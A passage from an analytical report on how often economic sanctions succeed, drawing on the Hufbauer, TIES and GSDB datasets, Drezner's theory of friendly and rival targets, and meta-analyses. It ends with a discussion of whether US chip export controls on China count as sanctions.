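| Modest policy change | A change that threatens neither the target's government nor its military strength | Greece blocks EU aid to Albania in 1994 to shorten the jail terms of ethnic Greek leaders | 22 of 43 (51%) |
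| Regime change and democratisation | A leader's removal, or reforms such as free elections that imply new leaders | The campaign to end apartheid in South Africa | 25 of 80 (31%) |
| Disrupting a military adventure | An end to fighting on a smaller scale than a major war, in which the sender takes no part | The League of Nations' sanctions on Italy over Ethiopia | 4 of 19 (21%) |
| Military impairment | A weaker rival, often in a major war, or a halt to a nuclear weapons programme | Western controls on the Soviet bloc | 9 of 29 (31%) |
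| Other major policy change | The surrender of territory, or another large change that fits none of the other categories | India's pressure on Nepal in 1989 over its ties with China | 10 of 33 (30%) |

"Modest" refers to how much the target would have to give up, however much the sender cares about the issue. Hufbauer and colleagues warn that "modest changes are not trivial changes". Their modest cases include the American hostage crisis in Iran, which dominated the last year of Jimmy Carter's presidency, and the Western dispute with Egypt over the Suez Canal in 1956, which led Britain and France to invade.

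Three of the four major categories have similar success rates. The exception, military adventures, has only 19 observations, and Pape disputed at least three of its four successes: Yugoslavia in 1921, Greece in 1925 and Suez in 1956. The fourth is American pressure on Egypt in the 1960s, and Hufbauer and colleagues find no success in the category since that decade. Their figures therefore support dividing goals into modest and major, but not ranking the major ones.

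### What senders got and what sanctions contributed

The 51 and 30 percent rates count only the successes that Hufbauer and colleagues credit to sanctions. The comparison is very different if we count every case in which the sender got at least part of what it wanted.

| Goal | Sender achieved at least part of its goal | Sanctions also contributed substantially |
|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 24 of 43 (56%) | 22 of 43 (51%) |
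| Regime change and democratisation | 47 of 80 (59%) | 25 of 80 (31%) |
| Disrupting a military adventure | 13 of 19 (68%) | 4 of 19 (21%) |
| Military impairment | 11 of 29 (38%) | 9 of 29 (31%) |
| Other major policy change | about 15 of 33 (45%) | 10 of 33 (30%) |

Senders achieved modest goals about as often as major ones, 56 percent of the time compared with about 53 percent. But Hufbauer and colleagues credit sanctions in 22 of the 24 cases where the sender achieved a modest goal, and in only 25 of the 47 where it achieved regime change. In their regression, which holds other factors constant, the odds that sanctions contributed substantially were about five times as high for modest goals, but senders were not reliably more likely to achieve them.

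Sanctions may contribute more to the outcome when the goal is modest. When the goal is major, armies, coups and domestic opponents often decide the outcome, as in Panama, where American troops removed Manuel Noriega after sanctions had failed. But scholars may also credit sanctions with modest successes because no other cause is obvious. Senders used covert action or military pressure in only 7 of the 43 modest episodes. If Arden frees a journalist after an aid cut, a historian will probably credit the aid cut, even if Arden had already planned an amnesty. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations without evidence of what similar targets did when nobody sanctioned them.

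A success in the major categories often involves no concession either. A government that falls in a coup has not changed its policy in response to a demand. Of the nine military impairment successes, five concern countries at war with the sender or under military pressure from it: Germany in the First World War, Germany and Japan in the Second, Argentina in 1982 and Iraq after 1990. The other four resemble bargaining over a weapons programme: South Korea in 1975, Taiwan in 1976, Libya, and the first phase of the dispute with North Korea in 1993–94. But Taiwan kept a secret reprocessing plant, and Hufbauer and colleagues score the later phase of the North Korean dispute as a failure. They also count American sanctions on India, Pakistan and Iran over their nuclear programmes as failures. The 31 percent success rate for military impairment is therefore a poor estimate of how often a government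 agrees to limit a weapons programme.

### The count extended to 2014

Hufbauer, in *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, adds 20 episodes to the 204 and divides the total at 1970. The percentages below follow from his counts.

| Goal | 1914–1969 | 1970–2014 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 7 of 11 (64%) | 16 of 35 (46%) | 23 of 46 (50%) |
| Regime change and democratisation | 7 of 17 (41%) | 22 of 73 (30%) | 29 of 90 (32%) |
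| Disrupting a military adventure | 4 of 10 (40%) | 0 of 10 | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Military impairment | 3 of 9 (33%) | 7 of 23 (30%) | 10 of 32 (31%) |
| Other major policy change | 2 of 16 (13%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 10 of 36 (28%) |
| All major goals | 16 of 52 (31%) | 37 of 126 (29%) | 53 of 178 (30%) |

Modest goals have the highest success rate in both periods, but their lead over all major goals falls from 33 percentage points before 1970 to 16 afterwards. In the later period, they lead "other major policy change" by only six points. Hufbauer writes that the ratio of success to failure drops as objectives become more difficult. That holds for modest goals against major ones, but the order of the major categories changes completely between the two periods. For the last three categories combined after 1970, his text also gives 15 successes in 53 episodes as a 22 percent success rate, but the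 correct figure is 28 percent.

Eleven episodes are too few to show how often modest goals succeeded before 1970, and the apparent decline afterward could easily be chance. If two of the seven early successes had gone the other way, the rate would have been 45 percent, almost the same as in the later period. If the episodes are independent of one another, underlying success rates from about 35 to 85 percent fit the earlier 7 successes in 11 reasonably well, and rates from about 30 to 62 percent fit the later 16 in 35 (95 percent confidence intervals).

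The evidence for a difference between modest and major goals is only slightly stronger. If both kinds of goal had the same chance of success, a gap as large as the one since 1970 would appear about 7 times in 100, and one as large as the gap for the whole period about once in 100. These calculations overstate the strength of the evidence because they treat all episodes as independent, and some are not. Canada's pressure on Japan and the European Community in 1977, for example, counts as two modest successes. The update adds only three episodes with modest goals, one of which succeeded.

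Verdicts on recent cases can change as well. In 2014 Hufbauer provisionally graded the sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme as a marginal failure. The next year Iran agreed to limit the programme, and in 2018 the United States left the agreement. A scholar grading the case in 2014, 2016 and 2020 could reasonably have given three different grades. Changing one failure to a success would raise the success rate for military impairment cases since 1970 from 30 to 35 percent.

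### Goals in the other datasets

The GSDB and TIES provide a partial check because they also list the sender's goals. But they don't classify those goals by size, so their categories overlap only loosely with those of Hufbauer and colleagues.

| Category in HSEO | Nearest objectives in the GSDB | Nearest issues in TIES |
|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | Human rights, terrorism, policy change | Release of citizens or property, human rights, drug trafficking, environment |
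| Regime change and democratisation | Regime destabilisation, democracy | Regime destabilisation |
| Disrupting a military adventure | Preventing war, ending war | Military behaviour |
| Military impairment | None specific to weapons | Strategic materials, weapons proliferation |
| Other major policy change | Territorial conflict, policy change | Territorial disputes, alliance choices |
| Excluded | None specific to trade | Trade practices, economic reform |

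The GSDB and HSEO results agree most clearly on regime change. Felbermayr and colleagues report that the 95 cases of sanctions meant to destabilise a government ended in failure more often than in success or a settlement. They also find that sanctions to prevent a war did better than sanctions to end one. That fits the idea that a target finds a demand harder to accept once it has committed its army, although it is also harder to verify that sanctions prevented a war, since the target may never have planned to fight.

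The GSDB's human rights and policy change objectives each include both modest and major goals. Human rights, with a success rate of about 67 percent among finished cases, covers freeing one prisoner as well as ending the persecution of a whole population. Policy change, which has the highest failure rate of the non-security objectives, can include anything from a small regulation to a nuclear programme.

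These comparisons also depend on when senders pursued each objective. Policy change accounted for over 60 percent of GSDB cases in the 1950s and less than 10 percent by the 2020s. In the 2020 account of the GSDB, almost half of all sanctions before the mid-1960s failed, so policy change may look difficult partly because it was most common when sanctions often failed. Human rights sanctions are newer on average, and many have no outcome yet. The 2023 study by Caetano and co-authors allows for unfinished cases, which reduces this problem. In that study, compliance was more likely when the sender sought democracy, and less likely when it sought policy change, regime change or an end to terrorism.

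That result conflicts with the approach of Hufbauer and colleagues, who group democracy with regime change because a sitting president may see a demand for clean elections as a demand to leave office. Their figures give no reason to separate the two, since 9 of the 30 episodes since the Cold War succeeded, most of them over elections, compared with 16 of the 50 earlier ones. The conflict may come from scoring. If a government holds an election that meets the sender's publicly stated demands, the GSDB compilers record a success without asking whether sanctions contributed.

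TIES has a marker for cases that concern only trade, so they could be compared with other disputes, but Morgan and colleagues calculate success rates only for the whole dataset. The nearest evidence is the gap that Morgan and Kobayashi found between security threats and other threats. Drezner also found that American disputes over trade, labour and the environment ended in a significant concession 59 percent of the time, far above the rate in HSEO. But the finding by Bapat and colleagues on salient issues is evidence against a higher success rate for such disputes.

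Trade disputes make up nearly half of TIES. If they succeeded twice as often as the rest, the strict success rate of 27 percent for the whole dataset would be an average of about 37 percent for trade disputes and 18 percent for the others. Applying the TIES average to a security dispute would then overestimate the chance of success by half.

However, whether a demand concerns trade does not determine whether its goal is modest or major. Belmark's demand that Arden stop subsidising its fishing boats is a trade demand, but it could bring down a government that depends on fishing towns for its majority. The 71 American demands for exemptions from the International Criminal Court are non-trade cases, and most would probably count as modest under Hufbauer and colleagues' definition.

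### Demands that are hard to size

Some demands are short and specific but very hard for the target to accept. In 1999 the UN Security Council demanded that the Taliban, who ruled most of Afghanistan, hand over Osama bin Laden. Hufbauer and colleagues class this as a modest goal. The Taliban refused, and still refused in 2001 as the United States prepared to invade. Surrendering one man did not threaten their army or, in theory, their government, but they evidently valued protecting him more than avoiding sanctions or war.

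Hufbauer and colleagues may class a goal as major rather than modest if the target takes the issue more seriously than the sender does. They also give pressure on sponsors of terrorism before September 2001 as an example of a modest goal, which implies that the same demand could be major afterwards. The classification therefore depends on the target's priorities and the date as well as the wording of the demand, which would also make a demand for AI talks hard to classify.

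Demands can also grow during an episode. The United States first sanctioned Cuba to obtain compensation for seized property, and only later tried to change Cuba's government and restrain its military ventures. HSEO has observations for the later aims but none for the compensation demand, so the Cuban case adds failures to the major categories but none to the modest one, even though the modest demand also failed.

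This rule can inflate the success rate for modest goals. Suppose Belmark makes 100 modest demands and wins 50. In ten of the disputes it loses, it then demands a new government and fails again. If those ten cases count only as regime change, the success rate for modest demands rises from 50 percent to 56 percent (50 of 90). The regime-change category gains ten failures, although each of those targets had already refused a smaller demand.

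Raising the demand doesn't always lower the chance of success. From 1991 the United States and the Netherlands pressed Indonesia to improve human rights in East Timor, which it occupied. Hufbauer and colleagues score this as a modest goal and a failure. In 1999 the same two countries pressed Indonesia to give up the territory altogether, and it did. They score that as a major goal and a success. By 1999 President Suharto had fallen during the Asian financial crisis, and the new government was in a weaker position to refuse.

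Hufbauer and colleagues emphasise a sender's most ambitious goal, so they normally don't list a modest goal separately when the sender also seeks regime change. For example, they class American pressure on Colombia in 1996 as regime change because Washington aimed to weaken President Ernesto Samper, although it also wanted stronger action against drugs. They list an episode twice if two ambitious goals matter equally.

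Under these rules, Libya's change of policy counts towards the success rates of three categories. The United States wanted a new government in Libya, an end to its support for terrorism, compensation for the victims of the Pan Am flight 103 bombing, and an end to its weapons programmes. In 2003 Muammar Gaddafi gave up the weapons programmes and changed other policies. Hufbauer and colleagues count the American sanctions as a success under both military impairment and regime change, though Gaddafi was still in power when their book appeared. They count separate UN sanctions on Libya as a success with a modest goal.

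### Whether goal size explains the difference

Hindsight alone could produce the gap. Hufbauer and colleagues classified goals partly by how much the target cared about them, and they did so after the episodes had begun, usually after they had ended. A target may seem to have cared more the longer it resisted. If that impression influenced the coding, some goals would have been classified as modest because the target yielded quickly.

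Several classifications suggest that goals were not labeled modest or major according to whether the sanctions succeeded. Hufbauer and colleagues classed the demand that the Taliban hand over bin Laden as modest, although the Taliban never did so. South Korea and Taiwan gave way within a year to mild American pressure over nuclear reprocessing, but both cases were kept among the major goals. Nearly half of the episodes with modest goals failed.

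But miscoding 14 of the 204 observations would be enough to close the gap. If seven of the modest successes were really major, and seven of the major failures were really modest, the success rates would be 35 percent for modest goals and 34 percent for major ones. If the only errors were failures wrongly coded as major because of hindsight, closing the gap would take about 21 of them. A better test would ask coders to grade each demand from the sender's first statement, without knowing how the dispute ended.

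A harder problem is that senders choose their demands, and a government that knows its opponent well may ask only for what it expects to get. The 51 percent rate would then reflect good judgement about when to make small demands, and a sender that reduced its demand in a stubborn dispute could not expect the same odds. Suppose Belmark asks Arden to free a prisoner because it has learned that Arden's cabinet wants to be rid of him. Its success would be weak evidence that a hostile state would free a prisoner it wanted to keep.

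Senders don't always choose so carefully. Hufbauer notes that governments often impose sanctions to satisfy public anger, with little hope of changing the target's policy. One of his examples is the American response after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, which HSEO records as a modest goal that failed. Such cases lower the success rate for modest goals. HSEO also includes almost no threats that were never carried out, which lowers the rate further if targets are especially ready to settle small disputes before sanctions begin. Careful choice of demands raises the rate, and nobody can tell from the data whether that effect is larger than the other two.

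This uncertainty matters less for a forecast if the new dispute resembles the old ones. A success rate near 50 percent is a reasonable starting point if the sender chose a modest demand because the target seemed ready to accept it, but the estimate should start lower if the sender chose it only because a larger demand had failed.

Two other influences probably exaggerate the gap. Van Bergeijk and Siddiquee found that the recoding between editions biased results upward for modest goals. Targets of modest demands were also somewhat more democratic on average, and HSEO records more successes against democracies than against autocracies. But these targets were hardly friendlier to the sender than targets of major demands, and they were slightly stronger and more stable. The regression by Hufbauer and colleagues controls for prior relations, trade links, economic size, type of government and the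 cost of the sanctions, and a modest goal still multiplies the odds of success by about four. This suggests that the type of target does not explain the whole gap, but the regression relies on the disputed scores for goals and contributions.

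## Friendly targets, rival targets and the cost of sanctions

Sanctions have also succeeded more often between friendly governments than between rivals. Hufbauer and colleagues rate relations between the two governments before each episode, and count sanctions as successful in 46 percent of observations where relations had been cordial, 33 percent where they had been neutral and 19 percent where they had been hostile. Governments still sanction their rivals. Daniel Drezner explains both patterns by arguing that a government that expects more disputes with an opponent is more eager to punish it and more reluctant to give in to it.

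### Why rivals threaten more and concede less

Drezner (1999), in *The Sanctions Paradox*, starts from the cost of deadlock, when the target refuses to concede and the sanctions stay in force. Both sides lose trade, aid or investment. The target weighs its loss against the value of the policy the sender wants it to give up.

A concession may also leave the target worse off in later disputes. If Arden hands over a border post, Belmark can use the post in their next dispute and may conclude that Arden will give in again. Arden has little reason to worry about either if it gets on well with Belmark and expects few serious disputes. If it expects many, it will put up with more economic damage before it yields.

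The same expectation makes Belmark more willing to act. Belmark gains nothing from damaging a friend's economy, so it will threaten a friend only when a ban would cost Belmark little and the friend a lot. But damaging a rival's economy weakens a state that Belmark expects to face again, so Belmark may prefer a lasting trade ban to doing nothing, even if the ban never changes the rival's policy.

A made-up example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose each unit of concession is a gain of 1 for Belmark and a loss of 1 for Arden. Rivals count the other side's gain as an equal loss to themselves and its loss as an equal gain, while friends do the same at a quarter of the weight. A trade ban costs Belmark 2 and Arden 10.

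If Arden and Belmark are rivals, Arden's net loss from the ban is 8, because it counts Belmark's loss of 2 as a gain. Arden loses 2 for each unit it concedes, so it will concede at most 4 units. If they are friends, Arden's net loss is 9.5 and it loses 1.25 per unit, so it will concede up to 7.6 units. Now suppose Arden's own loss from the ban were only 4. A friendly Belmark would lose 2 and count only 1 of Arden's loss as a gain, so it would not impose the ban. A rival Belmark would impose it, but Arden would concede at most 1 unit to avoid it.

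| Cost of the ban | Friends | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Arden loses 10, Belmark loses 2 | Arden concedes up to 7.6 units | Arden concedes up to 4 units |
| Arden loses 4, Belmark loses 2 | Belmark makes no threat | Arden concedes up to 1 unit |

These results follow the pattern Drezner predicts. When the target has much more to lose than the sender, he expects significant concessions from friends and moderate ones from rivals. When the gap is small, he expects minor concessions from rivals and no threats between friends. Belmark threatens its rival in both situations and its friend only when the gap is large, yet it gets its largest concession from the friend.

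Drezner opens with two cases from the early 1990s. UN sanctions on Iraq had more international cooperation than any earlier campaign and cost the country about half its pre-war national product, but Iraq still refused to give up any of Kuwait. The United States acted alone when it withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel to press it to stop building new settlements in the occupied territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused and lost the election of June 1992. His successor, Yitzhak Rabin, agreed to a freeze that August.

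The demands were very different in size, though, since Israel had to stop building settlements while Iraq had to surrender a country it had just conquered. The Israeli concession also came from a new government, after Shamir's defeat. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (Gurney, Fu and colleagues, 2026) criticises Drezner's model for treating a government as a single actor, which leaves out voters, firms and factions. It cites earlier research finding that American trade pressure on Japan worked better when it strengthened Japanese politicians who already wanted reform. Shamir's defeat looks more like that than like one government weighing costs. A friendly democracy may give way partly because its voters value the friendship, and not only because it has little to fear in the future.

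Drezner's book also compares American efforts to stop nuclear programmes in South Korea and North Korea, which is a fairer test because the demands were similar. South Korea gave way within a year, while North Korea made a partial concession in 1993–94 and later went back on it. But South Korea relied on the United States for its defence, so expectations of future conflict were not the only difference.

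### Success rates by prior relations

The figures by goal, also from Hufbauer and colleagues, are less orderly than the overall rates.

| Goal | Cordial | Neutral | Antagonistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 50% | 68% | 13% |
| Regime change and democratisation | 46% | 22% | 15% |
| Disrupting a military adventure | 20% | 33% | 0% |
| Military impairment | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Other major policy change | 56% | 29% | 0% |
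| All goals | 46% | 33% | 19% |

Neutral states granted modest demands more often than friendly states did. The 40 percent success rate for sanctions meant to impair a rival's military comes largely from wars. Sanctions on hostile targets succeeded in 9 of 48 observations, and 7 of those 9 successes involved military force or the threat of it. That leaves two successes in 48, or about 4 percent, that involved neither.

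It is harder to show that senders prefer to sanction their rivals. The National Interest's *Serious About Sanctions* reports that sanctions are more frequent between adversaries than between friends, and cost the sender more. Yet 48 of the dataset's 204 observations, fewer than a quarter, are hostile. Most pairs of states are not rivals, so rivals could still sanction each other at a high rate. The dataset can't settle the question because it doesn't include disputes without sanctions.

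Friends may also concede more for reasons unrelated to future conflict. Hufbauer and colleagues point out that friendly countries usually get more aid, trade and finance from the sender, and so have more to lose. They are also less likely to find a "black knight", a third country that replaces what the sender withholds. But trade alone explains little of the difference. The sender accounted for 33 percent of the target's trade on average in successes and 29 percent in failures, and Turkey won a modest concession from Italy although it bought only about 2 percent of Italian exports.

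### Testing every combination of factors

Other researchers disagree about whether friendly targets concede more. Drezner and Susan Allen found that allies do, while Drury and, separately, Krustev and Morgan found no support for this. Irfan Nooruddin and Bryan Early found that American sanctions did worse against allies.

One reason for such disagreements is that a regression's result can depend on which other factors the researcher includes. If senders use financial sanctions mostly against allies, a regression that leaves out the type of sanction may attribute to the alliance an effect that comes from the financial sanctions. A researcher who tries several versions and publishes one can also unintentionally report a result that arose by chance.

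Bapat and colleagues dealt with this by running a regression on every combination of their 18 factors, so each factor appeared in 131,072 regressions. They recorded the direction of each factor's estimated effect and its t-statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error. They treated a t-statistic above 1.65 as significant, a threshold that a factor with no effect would pass by chance about one time in ten. They called a factor robust if it passed in nearly every regression, and weakly robust if it passed in about half but its effect kept the same direction.

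Institutional involvement and heavy costs to the target had robust effects at both stages, but a formal alliance or long-running rivalry with the sender appeared to matter in only some regressions.

This is good evidence against a simple rule that friends give way and rivals don't, but weaker evidence against Drezner's argument. The method gives sensible and senseless combinations of controls the same weight, so it can hide a real effect that appears only with the right controls. Drezner also predicts the size of a concession, given the costs to both sides, while the regressions only separate success from failure and test each factor's effect on its own. Finally, a formal alliance is a narrow measure of friendship, since two governments can be on good terms without a treaty or quarrel often despite having one.

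The older data support the finding on costs. Leaving out Iraq, an extreme case, Hufbauer and colleagues estimate that sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3 percent of national product in successes and 1.6 percent in failures. For major policy changes outside the other categories, successes cost the target nearly eight times as much as failures. Successes cost less than failures only in attempts to stop a minor military adventure. Sanctions that combined financial, export and import restrictions succeeded 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for trade restrictions alone. Iraq shows that even enormous costs may not be enough when a government cares more about what it would have to give up than about those costs.

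The two datasets give opposite results for democracies. Hufbauer and colleagues record successes against 47 percent of democratic targets and 28 percent of autocratic ones, and suggest that autocrats can push the burden onto people without power. In TIES, Bapat and colleagues find that democratic targets conceded less often, although this result was only weakly robust. TIES includes far more trade disputes, in which an elected government may fear a backlash from the industry that a concession would expose to competition.

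### One sender or several

In TIES, sanctions by several states succeeded 51 percent of the time on the strict definition, compared with 31 percent for sanctions by a single state. Both figures are above the strict rate of 27 percent for all 1,412 cases, so they probably exclude cases with no known outcome. Studies of the older Hufbauer data had found that states did better alone.

Navin Bapat and Clifton Morgan investigated the contradiction in 2009. According to PoliSciData's *New Data Suggests Multilateral Sanctions Often Outperform Unilateral Ones*, they concluded that the advantage depends on how many issues are in dispute and whether an international institution is involved. They drew this idea from spatial models, which represent each government's preferred outcome as a point and show which compromises would move the result closer to it.

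Suppose Belmark and Corrin both want Arden to shrink its army, Belmark by half and Corrin by a third. Any cut of up to a third pleases both, so Arden cannot easily use it to split them. Now suppose they also demand fishing rights, which Corrin cares about more. Arden can keep its army and offer Corrin generous fishing rights, and Corrin may then leave the coalition. An institution makes that harder, because its members have agreed on a fixed set of demands and a member that settles separately breaks a public commitment. Several senders should therefore do better than one when they make a single demand, or several demands through an institution. Without an institution, a coalition with several demands may do worse than a single state.

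Bapat and Morgan found support for this in the TIES data. The later regressions fit it too, since institutional involvement reliably predicted success and the number of senders did not. But institutions may get involved mainly when many states already agree and the target has few friends, in which case the target's isolation explains some of the success.

McLean and Whang (2010), in *Friends or Foes?*, found that sanctions were more likely to succeed when the target's main trading partners supported the sender. International cooperation mattered less when the sender was the target's main trading partner.

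The old pattern has also faded in the Hufbauer data, at least for the United States. Hufbauer gives totals for all American cases and for unilateral ones, and subtracting the second from the first gives the record with partners.

| Period | United States alone | United States with others |
|---|---|---|
| 1914–1969 | 10 of 19 (53%) | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| 1970–2014 | 11 of 54 (20%) | 25 of 57 (44%) |

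Joint sanctions succeeded at about the same rate in both periods, while unilateral sanctions went from succeeding more often than joint ones to succeeding much less often. Hufbauer still warns that a large coalition can weaken sanctions, because its members may only agree on mild measures. The American record doesn't settle this because it doesn't separate small coalitions from large ones.

### Publication bias

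Journals may be more willing to publish studies that find a significant effect, and researchers may be less inclined to submit those that don't, which can make a whole literature misleading. A small study with a standard error of 0.5 needs an estimate of about 1 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, while a study with a standard error of 0.1 needs only 0.2. If only significant results are published, imprecise studies will have the largest estimates, even when the true effect is zero.

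Meta-analysis, the statistical combination of many studies, can detect this. Researchers regress the published estimates on their standard errors. A strong relationship suggests bias, and the regression's prediction for a standard error of zero is the corrected effect.

Researchers connected with Erasmus University Rotterdam have applied this method to sanctions three times. *Prior Political Relations Works* (Benalcazar Jativa, 2018) collected 60 estimates from 18 studies of whether friendly relations help sanctions succeed. Of these estimates, 68 percent were positive and significant, and none was significantly negative. A small positive effect remained after correcting for bias. *Does research on economic sanctions suffer from publication bias?* (Demena, Benalcazar Jativa and colleagues, 2021) covered 36 studies and three factors: prior relations, trade links and the duration of sanctions.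 The bias was large for all three factors and grew over time, and none had a significant effect after correction.

Demena and van Bergeijk (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions*, then reached a more favourable result from 334 estimates in 37 studies. They again found bias, which they class as modest to substantial, but they also controlled for up to 27 differences between studies, such as the dataset, the type of regression and the authors' discipline. With these controls, all three effects were significant and in the expected direction. Sanctions did better when the target was friendly, when it had strong trade links to the sender, and when the sanctions were short.

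Prior relations had by far the clearest effect, with a corrected coefficient of 0.695. If that comes from the kind of regression most of the studies used, each step from hostile to neutral to cordial relations roughly doubles the odds of success. The raw success rates of 19, 33 and 46 percent follow a similar pattern.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because 69 percent of the estimates for prior relations came from versions of the Hufbauer data. Studies of the same episodes can share coding errors, which correcting for publication bias doesn't remove. Demena and van Bergeijk also found weaker effects in studies that used TIES. The result changed between 2021 and 2025 with the use of a more elaborate model, so it depends on whether that model correctly describes the differences between studies. Friendly relations probably help, but by an uncertain amount.

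The coefficient for duration, -0.012, implies that an extra year lowers the odds of success by only about 1 percent. The raw difference is much larger, with successes lasting 4.4 years on average and failures 8.5, according to Hufbauer. But sanctions usually end when the target gives way, so a short episode is often the result of success, and a sender cannot improve its chances just by planning to stop early.

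### Targets that can retaliate

Most targets in the record were too small to do the sender much harm. Hufbauer and colleagues report that the sender's economy was larger than the target's in all but 16 cases, and more than ten times as large in 80 percent of cases.

*Economic Power in International Trade* measures how unequal such relationships are today. The paper models 80 economies and 50 industries, cuts nearly all trade between one pair of countries at a time, and lets firms look for other buyers and suppliers. Because the cut applies in both directions, it resembles a trade ban that the target matches. In the median pair, one country loses more than four times as large a share of its economic activity as the other. Only about one pair in seven is close to balanced. Canada and Mexico would each lose about a tenth of their activity if trade with the United States stopped, while the United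 States would lose about 1 percent or less.

China would lose proportionally less than its partner in every relationship except the one with the United States. By this measure, the United States therefore has the advantage when it sanctions China, but China is also the target that could inflict the largest proportional loss on it.

In the invented dispute between Arden and Belmark, the ability to retaliate deters a friendly sender and reduces what a hostile one can win. Suppose the ban still costs Arden 10, but Arden can retaliate at no extra cost to itself and raise Belmark's loss from 2 to 6. If they are rivals, Belmark still prefers the ban to doing nothing, but the most Arden will concede falls from 4 units to 2. If they are friends, Belmark no longer finds the ban worthwhile.

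The model in *Economic Power in International Trade* is a limited guide to real retaliation. It holds prices fixed and measures short-run losses, and its estimates for each pair of countries assume a near-total break in trade. A government can instead hold back a few goods that the other side can't replace quickly, as China has done in response to American chip controls. This may do far more damage than the value of the trade suggests. The estimates also don't measure how much loss each government would accept, and an autocratic government may accept more than an elected one.

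Using the TIES dataset, Bapat and colleagues found that the sender's own costs had no consistent effect on whether sanctions succeeded, but the dataset has too few expensive sanctions to show what happens when a target can retaliate forcefully.

### Major powers as targets

Hufbauer and colleagues score 161 observations with major goals. In 26 of them, the target was one of the eight states that ranked as great powers for at least part of the twentieth century.

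| Target | Observations | Successes | Successful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union and Russia | 6 | 0 | None |
| China | 5 | 0 | None |
| Japan | 4 | 1 | Second World War |
| Germany | 3 | 2 | Both world wars |
| Britain | 3 | 1 | Suez, 1956 |
| France | 2 | 1 | Arms sales to Taiwan, from 1992 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | Arab oil embargo, 1973 |
| Italy | 1 | 0 | None |
| All | 26 | 6 | |

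The overall success rate is 23 percent, but half the successes came in the world wars, when military force was mainly responsible. Without the five wartime observations, 3 of 21 succeeded, or 14 percent. All three targets were democracies, and none was hostile to the sender. In two of the cases, the senders controlled something the target badly needed, which was American-backed credit at Suez and oil in 1973. In the third, China got France to stop selling arms to Taiwan, although China's economy was then only a third the size of France's.

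Size alone does not protect a target. Sanctions succeeded about a third of the time when the sender's economy was less than ten times the size of the target's, the same rate as in the whole dataset. Hufbauer and colleagues advise against expecting much from sanctions on very large states that are also stable, hostile and autocratic.

The Soviet Union and China fit that description for most of the century, and none of the 11 observations against them counts as a success. The sender got at least part of what it wanted in two of them, the 46-year Western export controls on the Soviet bloc and the sanctions against the 1991 coup in Moscow, which collapsed within days. Hufbauer and colleagues judge that sanctions contributed little to either outcome. All five observations on China score 4 or less out of 16. They cover two phases of the Western embargo that began in 1949, Soviet pressure from 1960,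 the American response to the Tiananmen Square killings in 1989, and a separate American campaign that began in 1991.

Hufbauer writes that the Soviet Union, China and modern Russia have not been amenable to Western sanctions. That is slightly too sweeping, because the Soviet Union released British prisoners under economic pressure, a modest concession that even Pape accepts as genuine.

Eleven failures are also too few to prove that success is impossible. Even if the observations were independent, a true success rate of 24 percent would produce no successes in 11 attempts about one time in twenty. Several of the 11 were also not serious attempts to win a concession. The Western embargoes aimed mainly to weaken the two states' economies and armies, and Hufbauer and colleagues describe the American sanctions after Tiananmen as serving domestic politics more than pressing Beijing to change.

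## Whether US chip controls are sanctions, and what China has agreed to on AI

The Western embargoes on the Soviet bloc and China are the closest precedent for American controls on advanced chips. In both cases the United States withheld technology from a rival mainly to keep it weaker, and did not say what the rival could do to regain access. The success rate of sanctions is therefore a poor guide to such controls unless Washington wants a concession in return for lifting them. Whether China has conceded anything on AI is a separate question, and its agreements with the United States are vague.

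### Coercion and denial

A coercive sanction aims to change the target's policy, while a denial control aims to keep a capability from the target whatever its policy. Suppose Belmark stops selling sonar equipment to Arden. The ban is a coercive sanction if Belmark promises to resume sales once Arden frees a jailed journalist. It is a denial control if Belmark acts because Arden's navy fits the equipment to its submarines, and would keep the ban even if Arden freed the journalist.

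A coercive ban that has lasted twenty years has failed so far, because Arden still hasn't given Belmark what it wants. A denial ban of the same age may have worked the whole time, as long as Arden still has no sonar. Arden can end a coercive ban by conceding, but under a denial ban it can only find another supplier or build its own equipment.

Governments rarely say whether a restriction is meant to coerce, so an observer has to judge by their conduct. The best evidence of coercion is a stated demand, together with an offer to lift the restriction if the target complies. A restriction's purpose can also change. For example, a country might ban sonar sales to protect its fleet and, five years later, lift the ban in exchange for fishing rights.

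### The purpose of the chip controls

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, restricted sales to China of high-performance chips and the equipment for making them. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* quotes the official justification that China used such items "to produce advanced military systems including weapons of mass destruction". Officials also said China used them to speed up military decision-making and commit human rights abuses, but they set no condition for restoring sales.

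Under the foreign direct product rule, US officials also claim authority over goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. They applied the rule to the Dutch company ASML's lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, until the Dutch government adopted comparable controls. The Commerce Department expanded the US controls in 2023 and 2024. It also added 154 Chinese companies to its Entity List in 2023 and 264 in 2024, up from an average of 50 a year from 2019 to 2022. Exporters need a licence to send controlled US goods to listed companies. Many of the newly listed companies had helped Russia get around export controls, so listing them punished particular conduct and was closer to a sanction than the chip rule was.

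CSIS, a research institute in Washington, argues that the United States historically never treated export controls as bargaining chips and adjusted them only when an adversary's behaviour, the technology or the threat changed. This leaves a little room for coercion, because China might in principle have regained access to American chips if it had stopped using them for its army. But the Biden administration never offered that exchange. Beijing called the controls economic coercion meant to hold back its technological rise. It was describing a denial control, since it objected to losing the technology and had no demand to reject.

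The trade conflict of 2025 blurred the distinction between export controls and sanctions. After Trump announced very high tariffs on 2 April, China put export controls on several rare earths, metals used in strong magnets. In mid-May, after the Commerce Department clarified its rules on Huawei's Ascend chips, China stopped exporting rare earths entirely. The United States then restricted chip-design software and ethane, which is used to make plastics and has no clear bearing on security. In June China agreed to license rare earth exports, and the United States lifted its new controls and allowed licensed sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier limits.

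The same thing happened that autumn. In late September the United States extended its controls to subsidiaries of Chinese companies already on its lists, and two weeks later China announced comprehensive rare earth controls that also covered some goods made in other countries. Both governments soon suspended these measures for a year.

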